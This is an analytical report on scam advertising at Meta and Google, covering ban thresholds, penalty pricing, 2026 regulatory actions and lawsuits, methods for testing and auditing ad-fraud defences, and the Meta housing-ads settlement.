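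Meta's experience in China suggests that stronger enforcement works. Meta estimated that about 19% of its Chinese ad revenue came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team reduced this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had ordered stronger efforts against scams worldwide. Other causes may have contributed, but the share fell while the team was active and rose afterward, which is fairly strong evidence that the level of fraud depended partly on Meta's choices.

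Meta's public evidence of progress is harder to judge. Stone cited a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months, but people may have seen fewer scams or may have given up reporting them. In Japan, Meta's staff repeatedly searched its public ad library in the ways regulators were likely to, and deleted the scams they found. Stone denied that this was misleading because the deletions also removed the ads from Facebook and Instagram. But they made the library a poor sample of the ads people were seeing, because Meta had cleaned the most-searched part of it most thoroughly.

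### When to ban a suspect

Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a scammer, L the harm of banning an honest advertiser, and H the harm of leaving a scammer active. A ban causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × L, and leaving the account alone causes p × H. Banning is right when

p > L ÷ (L + H)

A 95% threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser (L) is 19 times as bad as leaving one scammer active (H).

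If a wrongful ban costs an advertiser $2,000 in lost sales before it wins an appeal, and an active scammer takes $8,000 from victims, the threshold is 20%. Suppose a platform with accurate scores has 10,600 advertisers. It gives 100 of them a 97% chance of being scammers, 200 an 80% chance, 300 a 40% chance, and the other 10,000 a 2% chance, which makes 577 scammers in all.

| Ban above | Scammers banned | Honest advertisers banned | Total harm |
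|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97 | 3 | $3.8 million |
| 50% | 257 | 43 | $2.6 million |
| 20% | 377 | 223 | $2.0 million |
| 1% | 577 | 10,023 | $20.0 million |

The 95% threshold spares 220 honest advertisers who would lose their accounts at a 20% threshold, but it leaves 480 scammers active. If the scores are calibrated, they already account for the fact that honest advertisers vastly outnumber scammers, so this imbalance is not a reason for more caution. If the scores are too low, so that 95% of the advertisers with a score of 80% turn out to be scammers, the platform is demanding more certainty than it thinks.

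The values of L and H are debatable. A ban can ruin a small business that depends on one platform, in which case $2,000 is far too low. But a scammer with a large budget can do millions of dollars of damage, so it makes sense to use a lower threshold for bigger campaigns rather than allow big spenders more strikes.

A company that considers only its own finances will choose a much higher threshold than the public would want, because victims bear most of the harm (H) while the company loses revenue whenever it bans an advertiser. The documents don't give Meta's reason for choosing 95%, but this difference in incentives would be enough to explain it.

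### Measures short of a ban

A platform can also use milder measures, which harm honest advertisers less and so make sense at lower probabilities. Suppose an identity check costs an honest advertiser $50 in delays and prevents a quarter of a scammer's harm, a little less than the largest fall Meta measured in its verification tests. The threshold for the check is

50 ÷ (50 + 2,000) = 2.4%

That is low enough to cover most new advertisers on a platform with a serious fraud problem. One Meta analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. (The last category is broad, so the share of actual scammers must have been lower.)

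Meta objected to the cost, estimating that verifying all advertisers would take about $2 billion and that blocking unverified ones could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Stone described verification as "not a silver bullet" and said that it works best alongside other tools. Verified advertisers in Taiwan still produced about half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones, which supports combining verification with other measures rather than omitting it.

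Spending caps on new accounts limit the damage while the platform gathers evidence. At $1.28 per thousand views, an account with a $50 daily cap can buy about 39,000 views a day. The cap has to cover all accounts run by the same people, or scammers will get around it by opening many accounts. A platform can also hold suspicious ads for human review, or stop optimizing them for conversions so that the system doesn't direct them to likely victims. Under any of these measures, honest advertisers would lose some sales but keep their accounts.

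### The case for and against penalty pricing

Meta's "penalty bids" are another measure short of a ban. Before each auction, Meta's software estimates the probability that the advertiser is a fraud, and likely scammers then have to pay more to win. Reuters doesn't give the formula, but a simple version would halve a suspect's bid before ranking it.

Suppose the honest shop bids $20 per thousand views. A suspect now needs to bid $40 to match it. A scam whose views are worth $30 per thousand loses the auction. The fake investment firm, whose views are worth $50, still wins, but pays $40 instead of $20. Penalty pricing therefore removes only the less profitable scams, and those that remain may well be the ones that take the most money from each victim.

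The main argument for penalty pricing is that Meta can apply it on weak evidence without closing anyone's account. It also works immediately and needs no human reviewer. Stone said that tests after its introduction showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue. If so, it did some good, and Meta didn't profit from it compared with doing nothing. But Meta may still have earned more than it would have by banning the same advertisers, which is the relevant comparison for the worst suspects.

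Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, objects that Meta profits from the penalty scammers pay, so the policy may encourage Meta to accept risky ads. In one case that fits this concern, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deception, and responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with the company but gave no date. Reuters tried to visit the company's listed address and found that it did not exist.

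Penalty pricing can't easily justify the 95% threshold either. Suppose the higher price costs an honest advertiser $500 and a ban would cost it another $1,500. A 95% threshold is then right only if the harm that remains after the penalty is one nineteenth of $1,500, or about $79. The penalty would have to prevent 99% of the scammer's original $8,000 of harm, which it can't do when some scammers are willing to pay the higher price.

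Uren supports a proposal by Rob Leathern, a former Facebook director, that platforms should give up all the money they earn from scam ads, perhaps to fund nonprofits that fight fraud. Penalty pricing would still deter scammers, but the platform would gain nothing by keeping them. However, the platform decides which ads count as scams, so it could keep more money by looking less carefully. The rule therefore needs an outside estimate of how many scams there are. Until such an estimate exists, penalty pricing is easiest to defend as a brief measure while the platform checks a suspicious advertiser.

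### Lawsuits and fines in 2026

Governments can make it more expensive for platforms to leave scammers active. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits there, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. By contrast, according to a document from November 2024, the revenue from legally risky scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

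That may no longer be true in Europe. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), millions of scam ads had received billions of views in the EU. The Commission wants Meta to establish who is behind its ads, make reporting easier and exchange warnings with banks. If it confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue of over $200 billion, the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, well above the $7 billion a year in the documents.

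Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year. Like Google's totals, these figures don't include the ads and accounts it missed.

In the United States, Santa Clara County sued Meta on 11 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026) reports that the county wants a court order, civil penalties and repayment of victims' losses. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. Its complaint alleges that Meta's design, targeting and optimization tools helped scammers reach the people most likely to respond, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. The office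 cites Reuters for several of its main figures, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm them.

Private lawsuits have had mixed results. A federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions against Meta over investment scams that cost victims nearly $30 million, because federal securities law barred the state claims (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). In a separate appeal by Facebook users, Meta argues that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of preventing all exposure to misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

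Another dispute concerns Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people publish. The Consumer Federation of America denies that the law gives Meta sweeping immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Meta's own tools could be important because Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped to create.

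## Testing the defences and having them audited

Courts and regulators now have to judge how well platforms' defences work. Google's 99% figure is of little use for this because it excludes the bad ads that Google missed. An operator can learn more by deliberately causing failures and by checking samples of what its filters let through.

### Replayed incidents and injected faults

The easiest test is to replay the logs of a past incident through today's monitoring and note whether an alarm goes off, and how soon. An alarm tuned on an incident will catch that same incident, so engineers should keep some incidents out of the tuning and test on those. A replay also can't show how bidders would have reacted if a guardrail had been active, because the log contains only what happened without it.

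Fault injection creates a new failure in a small share of traffic. These four faults would test much of an ad-delivery system:

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Remove one feature from 1% of requests | The coverage check raises an alarm for that slice, and the model uses a substitute value |
| Freeze the live model but keep releasing it as new | The age alarm goes off, because it measures the newest training example |
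| Delay the spending log by 30 minutes | The pacing software slows campaigns until records arrive again |
| Count every conversion twice | The anomaly stop still works, because it ignores conversions |

In the earlier example of a campaign that spends $10 a minute, a 30-minute delay would raise the overshoot from $50 to $300, unless the pacing software detects that no new records are arriving. A platform should run this test on campaigns it pays for itself and keep the resulting clicks out of the training data. It should also note which protections fail together.

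### Measuring the noise

Before engineers can conclude that a fault changed revenue, they need to know how much revenue varies by chance. They can measure this with A/A tests, in which they split traffic into two groups and give both the same system, so any difference is noise. Suppose 95% of such tests end with a revenue difference below 0.4%. A 0.3% gain from a new model in a test of the same size may then be noise, and a fault that reduces revenue by 0.3% could easily go unnoticed.

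A/A tests also check the statistics. At the usual 5% level, about one test in 20 should look significant by chance. If one in seven does, the calculation may be treating clicks as independent when they come in groups.

If both groups in an A/A test use the same model snapshot, the test leaves out the variation between training runs. A comparison of two model designs therefore also needs an A/A test with separately trained copies of the same design. Shared campaign budgets are harder to deal with because two identical systems draw on them equally, so an A/A test can show no problem even when a comparison of two different models would be biased.

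### Attacks by an authorised team

Attackers adapt to a platform's defences, so the platform also needs testers who try to get past those defences. The testers should have written permission and work on a contained copy of the system, with test accounts, pretend money and no connection to live billing or training.

A fixed budget makes the results comparable. For example, the team might get $500 and two weeks to bring an obscure kettle into the top ten by any method. If it succeeds for $200 before a new defence is added and fails with $500 afterwards, the defence has made the attack more expensive. The team should then study the defence and try again, as real sellers would.

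The copy has to include the whole pipeline, because an attack that fools the ranking model may not get past the search stage, as Yin and colleagues found. Some tests still have to run on the live system, because a copy has no real shoppers and its reviewers may know that a test is under way. Horwitz ran a live test with fake investment ads, and Meta could run similar tests itself, using ads that link to a harmless page.

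### What to record

For each fault or attack, the team should record whether a defence detected it, how long detection and containment took, and how much money and how many people it affected. Leaving out the failures makes the defences look much faster than they are. Suppose nine of ten faults trigger an alarm within five minutes, and the tenth runs unnoticed until the test ends after 24 hours. The average detection time is at most five minutes for the nine detected faults, but at least 2.4 hours for all ten.

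Money lost and people affected need separate records. A pricing fault might cost 200 advertisers $1,000 each, while a broken age filter might show gambling ads to 50,000 children without costing advertisers anything.

### Estimating what a filter missed

Injected faults cover only failures that somebody thought of. To estimate what a filter misses in practice, a platform can draw a random sample of what it let through and have people examine it. If the true share of bad cases is p, the chance of finding none in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

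upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If a random sample of 3,000 ad views that passed a filter contains no scams, the true rate of scams among the views that passed is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Suppose the filter checks 10 million views and correctly removes 9,000 scam views. If 0.1% of the remaining views are scams, it would have missed about 10,000 and caught fewer than half, even though the sample contained none. If the sample had contained six scams, the estimated rate would be 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07% to 0.44%.

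The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every bad case. If they recognize only 60%, the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. The platform can measure their recognition rate by adding known scams to their work. It also needs to show reviewers the page that customers see, since a cloaked scam will otherwise look harmless. It should sample views instead of ads, because a scam with a million views does more harm than one with ten.

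The same formula applies to injected faults. A defence that catches 20 out of 20 may still miss up to 14% of similar ones.

### What accreditation covers

Advertisers can't run most of these tests on somebody else's platform, so they depend on outside auditors. Accreditation by the Media Rating Council requires an accounting firm to check a company's measurements against industry guidelines. Google's *Description of Methodology* lists what its accreditation covers, including clicks and invalid clicks in search and display campaigns and a downloadable report on video ads. The accreditation excludes clicks in app and video campaigns, most breakdowns by demographic group, and the video figures on Google's ordinary dashboards. Accreditation of Google's counts of general invalid traffic is still pending.

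Accreditation means that a company follows the standard's counting rules. Its filters may still miss a lot of invalid traffic, and Google considers it unlikely that anyone can identify all of it. Google's accreditation also doesn't cover the calibration of its click model or the honesty of its advertisers. Meta gained a different accreditation in June 2025, for its controls over the content next to ads on Facebook and Instagram.

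The Media Rating Council published guidance in July 2026 on how its existing standards apply to AI. Those standards already require companies to test new models before using them and to disclose known biases and errors. But the council acknowledges that some areas still lack defined metrics or specific minimum requirements. Its planned standards will cover risks such as poisoning and collusion between algorithms in ad auctions.

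Until then, the council suggests questions that advertisers can ask, such as how often a company retrains its models and what it treats as the "truth" when developing them. The question about truth is especially useful for fraud filters, because if a company judges a new filter by the old one's results, the new filter will look accurate even if both miss the same bots.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

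The Digital Services Act requires broader checks of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including those from their recommender systems and ad selection. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

Meta (2024) reported that over 90% of the conclusions in its audit showed full compliance and that none were "adverse". This is Meta's own summary, and the percentage counts minor and major duties equally. Two years later, the Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the same law over scam ads. Both may be right, since they looked at different periods. Still, a high share of favourable conclusions is weak evidence that people are safe from scams.

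### When Article 15 of the AI Act would apply

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including backup plans, feedback loops in models that keep learning, and data poisoning. It applies only to high-risk systems, and most ad delivery isn't high-risk under the Act.

Job ads are the clearest exception. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended to place targeted job advertisements. A recruitment tool built for this purpose clearly fits, but a general ad system that also carries job ads is a harder case because the category depends on the system's intended purpose.

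Some uses of biometric data are also high-risk, such as inferring people's ethnic origin or emotions from their faces. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that infers customers' gender from their typing to personalize ads. The Commission considers this outside the high-risk category for biometric sorting, because gender is not among the sensitive characteristics that category covers.

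The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, including Article 15 in section 2. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including job ads. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 therefore doesn't yet bind any ad-delivery system.

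Even after December 2027, a system already on the market may be exempt at first, because the Act as adopted in 2024 applies the high-risk rules to existing systems only once their design changes significantly. In advertising, that probably wouldn't take long. Companies also lack official standards for what counts as robust enough. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management.

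### Meta's settlement over housing ads

A US settlement set a numerical standard for ad delivery, which neither EU law does. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System.

The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares the people who see a housing ad with those who could have seen it under the advertiser's targeting. For sex and for estimated race or ethnicity, the measure is

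variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's views|

While an ad runs, Meta's system measures the variance between a group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's views, then raises or lowers bids to bring the shares closer together. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 60% of the views, the variance is 10%. Each eligible person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in the previous 30 days. The system estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

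The two sides agreed on the share of ads that had to stay within each limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for housing ads with more than 1,000 views, from May to August 2024:

| Limit on variance | Required share of ads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
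| Race or ethnicity, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 views.

Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as reviewer, with the government's consent, and paid its fees. Guidehouse recalculated every result from Meta's totals for each ad and got exactly the same figures. It had no data on individuals, so it had to build an artificial dataset to test the calculation. The results depended on how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group.

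Some of Meta's daily samples of the eligible audience contained 385 people or fewer. A sample of 385 has a margin of error of five percentage points, as large as the stricter limit. Guidehouse calculated that, even in the worst case, the small samples could not have changed the outcome. Its review is strong evidence that Meta calculated correctly, but much weaker evidence that the totals Meta started from were right.

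The measure also has gaps. It counts every ad equally, however many people see it, as *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose 92 ads get 2,000 views each and eight ads get a million each. Meta could meet the 91.7% target by correcting only the 92 small ads, which get about 2% of the views. The paper shows that the terms allow this, but it does not show that Meta did it.

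The variance measure counts views, not the number of people who see an ad. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) gives the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times, for which the variance can be zero. A platform could also reduce variance by showing the ad to fewer men without showing it to any more women.

Imana and colleagues then ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced variance but raised the cost per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. An alternative that split each ad's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The outside reviewer could not have found this because it received no data on costs and ran no test ads.

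According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, court oversight was to run until 27 June 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension, so Meta's duty to use the system and report on it has ended. The department's case page lists five reviews up to October 2024, but the department last updated the page in January 2025.

A less noticed term required Meta to report every four months how many ads it had sampled to test its detection of housing ads, and how many housing ads it had missed. This term would be worth copying, since Google's and Meta's public figures on scam ads do not include a similar estimate of missed ads.

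### How much should stay secret

Google discloses the details of its filters only to auditors, so that fraudsters can't reverse-engineer them. That risk is a good reason to keep rules and thresholds secret. If a filter blocks any device that clicks more than 50 ads an hour, a bot operator who learns this will keep each device within the limit. The Media Rating Council's standards also require companies to protect their techniques.

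The argument for secrecy is much weaker for overall results. A fraudster who learns that 0.2% of bad views get through still doesn't know how to get one through. Google already shows advertisers how many clicks it filtered from each campaign each day, which is more useful to an attacker. A fraudster could buy a small campaign, send it a thousand bot clicks and see how many Google caught. Google declines to report general and sophisticated invalid clicks separately, for fear of reverse engineering, but on the same page it estimates that about 80% of invalid clicks are general.

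Publishing more detailed results carries some risk. Miss rates by country or ad format would show fraudsters where they are least likely to be caught, so a platform could reasonably publish them after a delay. Under a similar compromise in the Digital Services Act, platforms may remove information from a public audit report if publishing it would create serious security weaknesses, but they must give the Commission the full version.

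Outsiders still need a way to check the figures that a platform publishes. Tang and Yu (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning*, found that everyone in ad auctions needs clear accountability, but that most research had dealt with security, robustness and fairness. Imana and colleagues have since shown that outsiders can learn a lot without inside information, using paired ads that any advertiser could run.

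Paired ads can't show how many scams or bots a filter misses, though. To measure that, an auditor needs to draw its own random samples from the platform's logs and send its own test traffic. It could then publish the miss rate and its sampling method without revealing any filter rules.
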